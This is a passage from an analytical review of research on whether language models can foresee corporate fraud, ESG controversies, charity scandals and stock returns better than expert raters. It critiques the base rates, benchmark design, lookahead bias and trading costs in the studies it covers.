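| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
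| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Sugiura and colleagues conclude that even the best language models struggled, doing only slightly better than logistic regression. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but the test is too small to rank the methods confidently. With 224 reports, each AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be as good as the random forest or somewhat worse.

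The prompt also put the language models at a disadvantage. It stated that an accountant had verified the report and that the numbers were consistent, and it instructed the models to look for red flags outside the numbers, even though they were shown only tables. The random forest, which got its best score from the numbers, was not restricted this way. The language models also date from 2025 or earlier.

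Adding the text raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 0.10. Managers' language might hint at fraud, or the model might have recognized the company and recalled its scandal. Sugiura and colleagues checked for recall by asking models to name the company behind each report, and no model got more than 5% right. But in that check they gave the models only the tables, which contain no company names, so the check doesn't cover the input that produced the best score. The models also did no worse on recent years than on older ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the 224 reports span about a decade, so each year has only about twenty.

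Company size may also explain part of the success. The logistic regression tended to treat large companies as honest and small ones as fraudulent, and some language models gave the reputation of a company's auditor as a reason for trusting its accounts. Size and auditor reputation might be real signals, but a model can use them without finding anything wrong in the accounts. More than half of the test reports were fraudulent, so a model's precision on them would be a poor guide to its precision among ordinary companies.

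### A benchmark without honest companies

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and American cases. Its 295 items were built from 84 SEC enforcement cases. Only one of its three tasks resembles detecting fraud.

In that task, a model classifies a passage from a company's original filing as misleading or not. All 294 passages are labeled misleading and came from companies that the SEC had acted against. GPT-5.5 flagged 4% of them. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons before answering, flagged 24.5%.

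Liu and colleagues conclude that the models performed poorly, which the scores don't establish because the task includes no honest passages. A program that always answered "misleading" would score 100%. To judge the models, we would also need to know how often each one flags honest passages. GPT-5.5's 4% rate on fraudulent passages would be a useful signal if it flagged only 0.5% of honest ones, while Qwen3's higher score wouldn't help detect fraud if it flagged a quarter of all passages, honest or fraudulent.

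Many of the passages also contain no trace of the fraud. One comes from Tribune, a media company whose newspapers Newsday and Hoy had inflated their circulation figures. The passage reports that revenue rose by 2% in 2002 and describes which parts of the business grew. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model described it as a straightforward account and labelled it "not misleading". The benchmark counts this as an error, but a careful reader would probably have given the same answer.

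A correct answer can be just as uninformative. GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek model both flagged a passage from Premier Financial Bancorp because it reported loans of $332 million but total assets of about $62 million, which is impossible because loans are part of total assets. Neither model mentioned the actual fraud, which involved fictitious loans and concealed losses.

In another task, the models saw the original and the corrected accounts and judged whether the managers' explanation of the change was misleading. Nearly all scored 97% to 100%, but the right answer was "misleading" for all 34 items, and nobody has the corrected accounts while a fraud is still hidden. In the remaining task, models read a description of the misconduct and sorted it into one of five types. GPT-5.5 was right for 52%, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common type, improperly timed revenue. Such sorting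 could help an investigator organize old cases, but the task doesn't test whether models can find new ones.

The low scores suggest that the models weren't simply recalling the scandals. A model that recognized Tribune and recalled the circulation fraud could have answered "misleading" on that basis alone. Such recall usually makes scores too high in hindsight tests on famous frauds.

Neither benchmark includes an expert rating, so neither measures the gap between model and expert ratings. They also don't show whether a model would have noticed anything the company's auditors and analysts had not.

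### Predicting that a fraud will come out

Spotting a fraud and predicting its exposure are different tasks:

chance of exposure = chance of fraud × chance that a fraud there is exposed

Suppose company A has a 20% chance of committing fraud, but only a tenth of frauds at companies like it become public. Company B has an 8% chance of committing fraud, and half of frauds at companies like it become public. A is much more likely to commit fraud, but B is twice as likely to have a scandal (4% for B, 2% for A). A test based on scandals will therefore favor a model that ranks B as riskier. That ranking would suit an investor who fears a sudden fall in the share price, but would mislead anyone who wants to know which company to trust.

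Class actions make the problem worse. According to Dyck and colleagues, specialist lawyers respond to a large fall in a share price by filing suits and searching the company's reports for misstatements. A model that only predicts which shares will fall sharply will therefore have some success at predicting these lawsuits, so any such test should control for recent returns and press coverage.

### Class actions and the news

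A corpus released in September 2026 shows how a model that follows public discussion might behave around a scandal. The corpus, from *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani, 2026), contains 845 securities class actions from 2002 to 2025 and 70,500 related messages on X, formerly Twitter. Five tools scored how negative the messages were: two word lists (VADER and Loughran–McDonald), two small language models (FinBERT, trained on financial news, and a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets), and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

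The researchers tested whether the tool that agrees best with a human reader also produces the scores most closely related to the share price. One person labeled 400 messages for comparison. The researchers then correlated each tool's daily scores with the company's abnormal return, the part of a stock's return that market-wide movements don't explain. The table covers days when all five tools gave a nonzero score. Agreement of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Graded scores measure how negative a message is, while three-way scores only classify it as negative, neutral or positive.

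| Tool | Agreement with human | Graded, same day | Graded, next day | Three-way, same day | Three-way, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.74 | −0.070 | −0.044 | −0.085 | −0.032 |
| RoBERTa | 0.45 | −0.072 | −0.056 | −0.067 | −0.007 |
| Loughran–McDonald | 0.21 | −0.041 | −0.034 | −0.046 | −0.050 |
| VADER | 0.17 | −0.029 | −0.017 | −0.007 | −0.017 |
| FinBERT | 0.08 | −0.039 | −0.030 | −0.126 | −0.032 |

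With graded scores, the tools that agreed most closely with the human also had the strongest links to returns, on both the same day and the next. This pattern did not hold with three-way scores. FinBERT agreed with the human barely more often than chance, yet its three-way scores had the strongest link to same-day returns. They also had the strongest link to next-day returns when the researchers let each tool keep its own set of days. Agreement with human labels therefore did not reliably identify the best predictor. However, five tools are too few to establish much about how agreement and predictive strength are related, and none of the rank correlations between them is significant after correction for multiple tests.

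The timing matters more for warnings of a scandal. In eight of the ten comparisons in the table, the link is stronger with the same day's return than with the next day's. All the links are weak, since even a correlation of −0.126 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. Aravinthakshan and colleagues also found that the tone of messages was related to returns on earlier days, which it shouldn't be if messages only anticipate price changes. Some of the apparent foresight therefore probably comes from people discussing a fall that has already begun.

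Messages from accounts that mostly posted news had by far the strongest link with returns, at −0.261, compared with −0.083 for those from ordinary investors. Messages from spam accounts and from law firms looking for clients had no detectable link, although they made up more than a third of the total. The number of messages did not predict how far the price fell or how large the settlement was.

Every company in the corpus faced a lawsuit, so the data can't show whether negative messages predict which companies shareholders will sue. They do show how easily a model that follows the news could seem to have predicted a scandal. Suppose a newspaper accuses a company of fraud on 1 March. A model with web search reads the story and lowers its rating on 2 March, and an ESG rater that reviews companies once a year lowers its own in November. The model was eight months ahead of the rater but a day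 behind the newspaper. A test of the gap between model and rater should therefore record the date of the first public allegation against each company and count only the flags that came before it. Later flags summarise the news, which can still be useful to somebody who relies on slow ratings.

### Short sellers as a comparison

Some short sellers bet that a company has committed fraud that others have missed. They borrow its shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and some publish their accusations. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) examined American companies that misrepresented their accounts. Short selling rose steadily above its expected level over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and it rose more where the misconduct was severe.

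These short sales are better evidence of foresight than any of the language model studies offer. The bets are dated and came before the fraud was exposed. Short sellers also lose money when they are wrong, whereas a model's false alarms usually carry no penalty.

Karpoff and Lou started with companies whose misconduct had come to light and looked back at earlier short selling. Their result shows that short sellers were active before many exposures, but not how many heavily shorted companies were honest or how many frauds short sellers missed along with everyone else. They also found that misconduct came to light faster where short selling was heavier. Short sellers may have helped to expose the frauds they bet on, or they may have chosen the frauds that were easiest to uncover.

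Short interest (the number of shares sold short) is a strict control for a test of the gap and is easy to obtain, for the same reason as a market-implied rating is for credit. The 19-month buildup also suggests that a one-year deadline is too short for fraud, because a short seller who bet against a company a year and a half before its exposure would count as wrong.

There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model, like a short seller, flagged a named company for fraud before the first allegation, with a dated record of the flag and a full list of the other companies it flagged.

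## Ethical controversies and charity scandals

Courts record bankruptcies and regulators publish their fraud cases, but nobody has the authority to decide what counts as an ethical scandal. In practice, editors choose which stories to print, and data companies then decide which of those stories count. Svanberg, Ardeshiri and colleagues (2022), in *Corporate governance performance ratings with machine learning*, define a governance controversy as questionable conduct that the media have covered, so a bribe at a company that reporters ignore would not qualify.

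### Who decides what counts

The base rate of controversies depends heavily on the category. Of the 2,517 companies in that study, about 20% had a governance controversy between 2009 and 2018. About 80% of the same companies had a social controversy, such as one over working conditions or product safety, according to Svanberg, Ardeshiri and colleagues (2023), in *Must social performance ratings be idiosyncratic?*. Predicting that a randomly chosen company will have a social controversy within ten years would therefore be right about 80% of the time. Because so many companies qualified, the researchers raised the threshold to six or more controversies, which 561 companies met.

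Data companies also disagree about which events to count. Boucher, Le Lann and colleagues (2023) compared the incident measures of Sustainalytics and Asset4 in *Are ESG ratings informative to forecast market risk?* The rank correlation was 0.43 in Europe and North America and 0.34 in the Asia-Pacific region. A model could easily pass a test with one provider's list and fail with the other's.

Large companies attract more controversies. Several measures of size were among the most important predictors in the governance study, and Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that company size biases their ratings. Part of the effect reflects more actual misconduct, since a company with 200,000 employees has more people who can misbehave. The rest comes from heavier press coverage. As with fraud, a model that rates famous companies lower can therefore appear to predict misconduct when it only predicts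 press attention.

A model trained on news can also match the label because both come from the same articles. *Predicting Companies' ESG Ratings from News Articles Using Multivariate Timeseries Analysis* (2022) explains that Refinitiv, which took over Asset4's ratings, bases its controversies score on global media. RepRisk, which sells data on such incidents, uses BERT language models it trained on a million human-labeled documents. If one language model lowers a company's score after reading about a dam collapse, and another then labels three years of stories about the trial as negative, the first will appear to have predicted those labels. A fair test has to control for earlier controversies and count only new events.

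### What ESG ratings predict about later news

The best evidence on whether expert ratings predict ESG news comes from Serafeim and Yoon's *Stock price reactions to ESG news*. They averaged each company's ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (whose ratings later became Refinitiv's) to get a consensus, and measured how much the three providers disagreed.

The news scores came from TruValue Labs, whose software rates how positive or negative each day's ESG news about a company is. According to CFA Institute, its sources include media, advocacy groups, analysts and regulators. Serafeim and Yoon used only scores based on at least five articles, because the software is unreliable with fewer. That is sensible, but it excludes most news about little-known companies. Their 2021 working paper had 31,854 observations from January 2010 to June 2018, according to Kellogg Insight's *How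 Useful Are ESG Ratings for Sustainable Investors?* (2021).

Ferraro's *ESG News and Market Reaction* found that companies with a higher consensus rating from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters had more positive news afterward. The tone improved steadily from the lowest-rated fifth of companies to the highest. The consensus predicted the news much less well when the raters disagreed widely. MSCI's ratings were the best predictor, with Sustainalytics close behind and Thomson Reuters far behind both.

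Serafeim and Yoon then measured stock returns from the day before the news to the day after. Among companies with low ratings, returns were 0.75 percentage points higher after good news than after bad. Among highly rated companies, the difference was 0.34 points. They infer that investors already expect good news from highly rated companies. This explanation seems incomplete, because bad news about those companies should then be more surprising, which would widen the difference. Prices also responded less to news when the raters disagreed.

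To study disagreements between raters, Serafeim and Yoon simulated an investor who bought companies that MSCI rated highly and the other two raters rated lower, and bet against companies with the reverse pattern. In the working paper, this strategy earned an abnormal return of 4.27% a year. When they tested longer holding periods, prices took about three years to reflect the ratings.

They made no prediction in advance about which rater would do best, so the simulated investor seems to benefit from hindsight about MSCI's record. This advantage is probably modest, since there were only three raters to choose from. A broader study gives more reason for doubt. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) examined seven raters and more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020. They found very little evidence that ESG ratings were related to returns, and little support for a special role for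 uncertainty about ratings.

The tone of news is also an imprecise measure of scandal, because a rating could predict tone by identifying companies that announce many solar farms. Boucher and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Champagne and colleagues from 2019, which found that a rating one unit higher reduced the probability of adverse ESG events in the following year by 8%, after controlling for financial performance.

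### Adding a language model as one more rater

Suppose three raters each give a company 70, and a language model is averaged in as a fourth rater and gives it 30. The average falls to 60, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings grows from zero to 40 points. Serafeim and Yoon's results suggest that the new average deserves less confidence, but they don't show that the company is worse than the raters thought.

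Averaging can also cancel out the information in the differences between raters, as *Peer Group Matters* (2026) points out. A company rated 80 and 20 gets the same average as one rated 50 and 50. The incremental regression avoids this if it gives the model and each rater separate coefficients.

The MSCI result suggests that a rater's disagreements are worth following if that rater has a good record. Applying this standard to a language model means scoring its forecasts of news for several years, comparing them with each rater's, and only then testing its disagreements on later years. The result can't be assumed to hold for language models, because MSCI's analysts collect their own data, while a language model may mostly repeat what the raters and the press have already published.

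ESG gaps also have to be large before they are unusual. Boucher and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.61 between ESG raters, compared with 0.99 between the main credit agencies. If two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

√(2 × (1 − r))

in units of the scores' own standard deviation. This gives 0.88 for ESG ratings and 0.14 for credit ratings. If the differences follow a normal curve, two ESG raters will be at least one standard deviation apart on about a quarter of companies. A model that far from MSCI is behaving like an ordinary second rater.

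Boucher and colleagues found more direct evidence that agreement among raters matters. They tested whether adding ESG ratings to financial data improved forecasts of how much a company's share price would fluctuate for company-specific reasons. The ratings clearly helped in Europe, but results in the other two regions were mixed. In all three regions, the ratings helped more when the test covered only companies on which the raters largely agreed. They forecast volatility rather than scandals, but their results are another reason not to assume that an extra opinion will be most useful for the most disputed companies.

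### Old ratings that changed later

Anyone who repeats Serafeim and Yoon's study with a fresh download may get different ratings for the same years. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared two copies of Refinitiv's ratings for 2011 to 2017, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. In the later copy, the median overall score was 18% lower and the median environmental score 44% lower. Companies had also moved to a different tenth of the ranking in 59% of cases, and only 70% of the top tenth was the same in both copies.

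Most of this came from a new method that Refinitiv announced in April 2020 and applied to past years. It weighted topics differently for each industry. It also cut the score for an unanswered yes-or-no question from half a point to zero. In a simplified score with ten questions, a company that answered "yes" to six and skipped four would drop from 80 to 60 without doing anything differently.

Smaller changes continued without announcement. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the old scores changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of companies.

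The revisions made the ratings look better at predicting returns. In the original copy, environmental and social scores had no relation to later returns (t = 0.06). In the rewritten copy, companies scoring one standard deviation higher had later returns 0.94 percentage points higher a year (t = 2.43). Companies whose shares had done well in a given year also tended to have their environmental and social scores for that year revised upward relative to others. Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, because investors pay for ratings that seem to predict returns. The pattern fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the new rule on unanswered questions favored companies that disclose a lot, and those companies may have done well for other reasons.

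Using today's Refinitiv file to measure the gap between the model's and Refinitiv's scores can create disagreements that never existed. Suppose Refinitiv gave a company 80 in 2016, and a model that reads only documents from 2016 also gives it 80. If the file now lists the 2016 score as 60, the researcher will record a gap of 20 points and look for what Refinitiv missed.

Revisions can also give the rater hindsight. If a provider lowers a 2016 score because of a scandal in 2018, the old rating will appear to have predicted the scandal, and the model will appear to add less than it did. This is the reverse of the usual lookahead bias, which favors the model. Berg and colleagues found virtually no correlation between the revisions of early 2021 and changes in RepRisk's controversies score. That is reassuring, but it covers only six weeks, and they had no data to run the same check on the much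 larger revision of 2020. A backtest needs the version that preserves the ratings as they stood on each date, which Refinitiv began selling in January 2021.

### Machine-made scores and controversies

No published test seems to compare a language model's ESG scores with later controversies. Researchers usually check such scores against existing ESG ratings. *ESGLens* (2026) used language models to summarize company reports and a small neural network to predict the scores of LSEG, Refinitiv's parent. The best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the real scores, so they accounted for about 23% of the variation. This design counts every difference from LSEG's scores as an error, even if the system detected a real problem that LSEG overlooked.

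Older machine-learning studies do use controversies as the outcome. Svanberg and colleagues trained nine algorithms on 114 facts about each company's governance, such as the makeup of its board. About 75% of the companies flagged by the most precise algorithm, a random forest, had a governance controversy, compared with about 20% of all companies. That works out to roughly 86 correct flags out of 114. The random forest found only 17% of the companies with a controversy, and its AUC was 0.78. Refinitiv's own governance rating barely separated companies with controversies from those without.

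Svanberg and colleagues say their method has "predictive validity", but they averaged each company's governance data over the same ten years in which the controversies occurred. If a bank had a scandal in 2012 and then set up an ethics committee, the algorithm could learn to associate ethics committees with scandals. The researchers state that they were not trying to model a company's risk from its past data. The study therefore shows that companies with and without controversies look different, but it doesn't show that the method can forecast controversies. The algorithms appear to beat Refinitiv's expert rating, but they were trained on controversies and the rating was never fitted to them.

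In a student project, Schmitz (2021) reports that the share of companies with an environmental controversy was 93 times as high among those flagged by random forests as among all companies, compared with 5.6 times for social and 4.3 times for governance controversies. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the environmental figure is possible only if fewer than 1.1% of all companies had such a controversy. If only 0.1% did, more than nine in ten flags would still be false alarms.

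Social media might give earlier warning. *AI-Powered Sustainable Finance* (2026) describes a 2023 system by Lheureux that looks for signs of coming controversies in the tone of Twitter posts, and says it lets investors act before the news covers a controversy or raters respond to it. This claim calls for caution, because much of the apparent predictive power of the posts about shareholder lawsuits described earlier probably came from people discussing events already under way.

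### Charity scandals that have a date

Charities have no share price or bond spread to reflect outsiders' opinions, and most get little press coverage. A test therefore needs events with recorded dates, and the choice of date affects the result. Oxfam staff in Haiti paid for sex after the 2010 earthquake, and the charity investigated in 2011. *The Times* broke the story in February 2018, the Charity Commission for England and Wales opened a formal inquiry within days, and its report followed in June 2019. A model that rated Oxfam as untrustworthy in 2012 would have been right about the charity but wrong if it had forecast a public scandal within three years.

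Four kinds of event are usable, though none is ideal. The frequencies are rough.

| Event | How common | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of assets reported on a US tax filing | About 0.1% of filers a year | The charity has to discover and admit it |
| Formal inquiry by the Charity Commission | About 0.06% of charities a year | Some concern missing accounts, not abuse |
| Charity Navigator advisory | Varies with its policy | Often follows press reports or official action |
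| Withdrawn GiveWell recommendation | A handful in total | Usually reflects cost-effectiveness |

The American filing is the most useful for a large test. Charities above a certain size must state whether they discovered a "significant diversion" of assets, such as theft, during the year. The threshold is the lowest of $250,000, 5% of the charity's annual receipts and 5% of its total assets. *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 that more than 1,000 nonprofit organizations had disclosed a significant diversion in filings from 2008 to 2012, or a little over 200 a year among more than 200,000 filers. A charity with good accountants is more likely to find a theft and report it, so a model that correctly favors well-run charities could be scored as wrong.

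Withdrawn recommendations are especially easy to mistake for early warnings of scandal. GiveWell removed GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, from its list of top charities in August 2022 because other programs seemed more cost-effective. In 2023 GiveDirectly disclosed that it had lost about $900,000 to fraud in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The removal had nothing to do with fraud, so it would be wrong to score it as a successful forecast.

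### A feasible test for charities

No well-known study has tested whether charity ratings, or a language model's disagreements with them, predict any of these events. With a base rate of 0.1%, a simple forward test would need about 87,000 charity-years to detect a doubling of risk, ten times as many as the fraud test needs with a base rate of 1%. Charity Navigator rates enough charities for that, but running a model several times on each of 87,000 sets of documents would be expensive.

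A cheaper design runs the model on a sample of charities after the outcomes are known. On one day, the researcher saves every charity's latest filing, website and star rating, along with a copy of a model with downloadable weights, and publishes the hash of the prompt and the planned analysis. Filings for the following year arrive over about the next two years. The researcher then matches each of the about 200 charities that reported a diversion of assets with four that didn't but had the same star rating, size, field and independent audit status. The saved model judges all 1,000 from the saved documents. It can't have learned the outcomes, because its training ended before they happened.

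If the model flags a tenth of all charities, and flagged charities have twice the risk of diversion of the others, it should flag about 18% of the charities with diversions and 10% of the comparison group. The expected difference is 3.2 standard errors, which the test would detect about nine times out of ten. If only half the charities with diversions have star ratings, two years of filings would supply enough cases.

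The comparison group makes diversions look far more common than they are, so the researcher has to convert the result back to the real base rate. In this example, a flagged charity has a 0.18% chance of reporting a diversion within a year, or about 1 in 550. That could help an auditor decide which accounts to check first, but a donor who dropped every flagged charity would drop about 549 that reported no diversion for each one that did.

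## Stock returns

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if its accounts are honest and $60 if they hide a large loss. Credit agencies and stock analysts see nothing wrong, but a language model puts the chance of a hidden loss at 90%. If investors also put it at 90%, the shares already trade at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = $64. Someone who bets against them gains $4 nine times out of ten and loses $36 the tenth time, for an average profit of zero. Even if the model is right to doubt the company and the raters are wrong, investors can't expect to profit from the disagreement, because the share price already reflects the risk. If investors had put the chance at only 10%, the shares would have traded at $96, and the same bet would have had an expected profit of $32.

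A test on stock returns compares the model with investors as well as raters. If the model's disagreements with raters predict returns, raters and investors probably both missed something. If they don't, the raters may still have been wrong, because investors may have noticed the problem first, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Abnormal returns and trading costs

If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it gains 2% in a month when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return (the part that the market doesn't explain) is 0.8%. Researchers usually estimate the average abnormal return of a portfolio, called alpha, with a regression:

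return = α + β × market return + effects of other factors + error

The other factors typically include company size, how cheap the shares are relative to the company's book value, and momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep rising. If the test leaves them out, a model that gives high ratings to fast-growing technology companies will look skilled in any year when their shares do well.

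A long-short portfolio buys the shares that the model rates highest and sells short an equal value of those it rates lowest, so that general market movements largely cancel out. Suppose the portfolio has $10,000 on each side, and in one month the highest-rated shares gain 1.5% and the lowest-rated gain 0.7%. It makes $150 on the first group and loses $70 on the second, a profit of 0.8% of the amount on each side. If each purchase or sale costs 0.05%, opening and closing both sides costs 0.20%. Borrowing the shares at 0.5% a year costs another 0.04% for the month, which leaves a profit of 0.56%.

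If the model's judgments change every day and the trader replaces every holding each time, the same skill earns about 0.04% a day before costs. The trades cost 0.20% a day, so the trader loses money quickly.

### Trading on the gap with human analysts

In the best-known early study of language models and stock returns, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had ChatGPT score news headlines and found that the scores predicted the next day's returns. The relation was stronger for small companies and after bad news. Lookahead bias has since cast doubt on many backtests of this kind. The study also tested the model against the market and used no expert ratings.

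In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) traded on differences between a model's forecasts and those of experts. Their "AI analyst" combines three machine-learning methods and is not a language model. It uses company accounts, economic data and the text of company filings, but no analysts' forecasts. They compared it with human analysts' target prices, which are forecasts of a share's price in twelve months. From 2001 to 2018, the AI analyst was closer to the actual price in 55.9% of cases.

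Each month they simulated buying a stock if the AI analyst's forecasts were more often above the humans' than below them, and shorting it if the reverse was true. The portfolio earned between 0.75% and 1.66% a month, depending on how many days of forecasts it used and which risk factors they adjusted for. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports an abnormal return of 8.08% to 14.19% a year from a later version.

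This is the most direct evidence that a gap between a machine and expert forecasters can predict returns, but it offers little support for claims that such gaps reveal hidden trouble. The profits were statistically significant only for the stocks that the portfolio bought, where the AI analyst's forecasts were higher than the humans'. Disagreements in the other direction did not reliably produce profits. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because analysts are generally too optimistic. The median target price was 8% too high, so a forecaster without that bias will set lower targets than the analysts for many sound companies.

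When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to remove the predictable errors from the analysts' forecasts and then traded on the AI analyst's remaining disagreements, the return fell to between 0.39% and 0.75% a month. About half of the original profit came from knowing how analysts tend to err, which doesn't require discovering anything about a particular company. The rest may be somewhat inflated, because Cao and colleagues "kept training and improving the model" until they were confident that it beat the analysts.

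They also examined the cases where the AI analyst and the humans disagreed most. The AI analyst was right more often at companies that file many announcements, and the humans were right more often at companies owned largely by institutional investors. Across all forecasts, humans did better on small companies and on companies with high debt. The abstract of the later version by Cao and colleagues also lists financial distress among the areas where humans do better. The AI analyst therefore did worse than humans on companies where a warning would matter most. The human forecasts also contained information that the AI analyst lacked, since adding them to its inputs produced forecasts that beat the AI analyst alone 55.8% of the time.

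A language model's reading of an analyst's report can also disagree with the analyst's own rating. In *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, Lv (2025) used Meta's Llama 3 8B to convert 1.2 million reports from 2000 to 2023 into lists of numbers, then fitted a regression to predict each stock's return over the following year. Buying the stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting those with the lowest earned 1.04% a month, of which 0.68% was abnormal return (t = 2.64). Most of the predictive power came from reports that were gloomy in tone, often accompanying a downgrade, but favorable about the company's long-term prospects.

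In these cases the rating was a poor summary of what the analyst had written. The model found valuable information in the analyst's text that the recommendation had left out. As with the AI analyst, the profitable disagreements were those in which the model's assessment was more favorable than the rating.

### When the model and the humans are both wrong

Agreement between a model and human forecasters doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reran about 1,300 weekly contests from Forcerank, a website where members of the public ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the next week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from their returns over the previous twelve weeks, without seeing their names.

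The humans' and GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.28, and both tended to be wrong. Both favored shares that had just risen, but returns tended to reverse over such short periods, so high rankings were followed by lower returns. GPT-4o relied on recent returns even more than the humans did. It gave the latest week over ten times as much weight as the week before, compared with about three times for the humans. Adding a summary of research on this mistake to the prompt reduced the tendency by only about 40%.

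GPT-4o is far behind current models, and the contestants weren't professional analysts. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether differences between the two rankings predicted returns. Any such test should control for recent returns. Otherwise, a difference between the rankings may mean only that the model reacted more strongly to those returns than the humans did.

### Two live tests from 2025

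Two research groups began collecting live forecasts in spring 2025, after chatbots that could search the web had become widely available, and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) tested a leading American chatbot, which they don't name, on the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies. Each night from April 2025 to January 2026, the chatbot searched the web and rated every stock in the index from −5 to +5. Chen and Pu then simulated buying the 20 highest-rated stocks at the next morning's opening price and holding them until the following morning. This portfolio gained about 50% over the period, against 26% for the index. Its abnormal return was 0.184% a day (t = 2.46), or roughly 46% a year.

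In *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) collected 2,845 forecasts from Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports. The tool predicted whether stocks in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, would rise or fall over the next week, month or quarter. Between May and October 2025, its accuracy was indistinguishable from chance for all three periods, and portfolios based on its forecasts did worse than the index.

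The results conflict less than they appear to, because Chen and Pu's success comes from the top 2% of stocks, whereas Pan and colleagues measured accuracy across all their forecasts. Across the whole Russell 1000, the daily scores from Chen and Pu's chatbot also had zero correlation with the next day's returns. Widening the portfolio from the 20 highest-scoring stocks to the top 100 reduced the abnormal return to about 0.12% a day, and there was no pattern in the middle of the ranking.

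Even the skill in the top-ranked forecasts would be hard to detect by counting right and wrong answers. Daily returns in the Russell 1000 data have a standard deviation of about 3%. If returns follow a normal curve, an average edge of 0.184% means beating expectations on only about 52% of days. The margin of error for 2,845 independent forecasts is nearly two percentage points either way, and it is wider in practice because stocks move together and the forecast periods overlap. The top 2% would be only 57 forecasts, which would have a much wider margin of error.

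The forecast horizon explains less of the difference. Chen and Pu's chatbot also rated stocks for the coming week, and its top 20 earned 0.17% a day (t = 2.32), although the result for the coming quarter was weaker and not significant (t = 1.30). The choice of companies probably matters, since many analysts follow almost every Nasdaq 100 company. The two studies also used different AI products. Neither study lasted a full year, and the market was favorable, with the index gaining 26%.

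Pan and colleagues explain their result by noting that Gemini's outlook followed the tone of its sources and the company's visibility in them, neither of which predicted returns. This supports the suspicion that some gaps between models and experts reflect press coverage. Pan and colleagues also conclude that the content of the public internet, rather than the model's ability, limits such forecasts. That may be true, but a test of one product can't establish it.

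### How solid is the 46%?

A regression table in Chen and Pu's paper gives a different result for the same portfolio, 0.334% a day (t = 2.96). They may have updated the table but not the text. The smaller figure in the text fits the rest of the paper better, because the average return in the table would compound to about 75% over the 158 trading days, and they report 50%.

Trading costs are also uncertain. On an average day, 57% of the 20 stocks were new. Chen and Pu estimate that costs would take less than a tenth of the profit, because the gap between buying and selling prices was about 0.02%. That estimate is reasonable for a small investor. But if each trade cost 0.05%, as in the earlier example, the daily cost would be about 0.057%. The abnormal return would fall to 0.127%, with a t-statistic of about 1.7, which is no longer significant.

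The forecasts seem fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the question about 350 times for each of 30 stocks, the averages from one half of the answers correlated at 0.94 with the averages from the other half. But the portfolio used a single answer per stock, and single answers had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the averages, so averaging several answers might have improved the forecasts.

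The test's main strength is that the chatbot made every forecast before the outcome was known. The top 20 probably contained some useful information. But almost no investor has sustained returns close to 46% a year, and impressive results from short tests usually overstate the true effect.

### A chatbot with a formula

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from the Spanish securities regulator, reports a live test over the same ten months. On the first trading day of each month, four chatbots scored the companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index. The simulated portfolio bought the five with the highest scores and shorted the five with the lowest.

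The researchers asked the chatbot for the scores in three ways. In the simple prompt, they told it to act as a financial manager and rate each stock's prospects for the month. In the structured prompt, they gave it a formula with weights for twelve measures, such as price relative to earnings, profit growth and recent price momentum. In the third version, a person checked the structured answers and had the chatbot correct its mistakes. The table shows each portfolio's monthly return above the index, with t-statistics in parentheses.

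| Chatbot | Simple prompt | Formula | Formula with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% (−0.59) | 1.5% (1.41) | 3.0% (2.02) |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% (0.45) | 2.4% (1.22) | 2.7% (1.68) |
| Gemini | 0.9% (0.62) | 2.8% (2.89) | 3.0% (3.12) |
| Perplexity | 0.5% (0.26) | 2.3% (3.13) | 3.5% (3.01) |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that chatbots can beat the market if people guide and supervise them. The simple prompt, which is closest to how most people would ask for a model's opinion, produced no reliable results. The better results came with a formula that people had designed, so the formula may explain them. The study doesn't include the right comparison, which would have been a spreadsheet that applied the same weights to correct data.

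The simple and structured prompts ran on the first trading day of the month, but the human corrections could take longer. So the people making the corrections may have seen how the month was going, even though the chatbots were supposed to use only earlier information.

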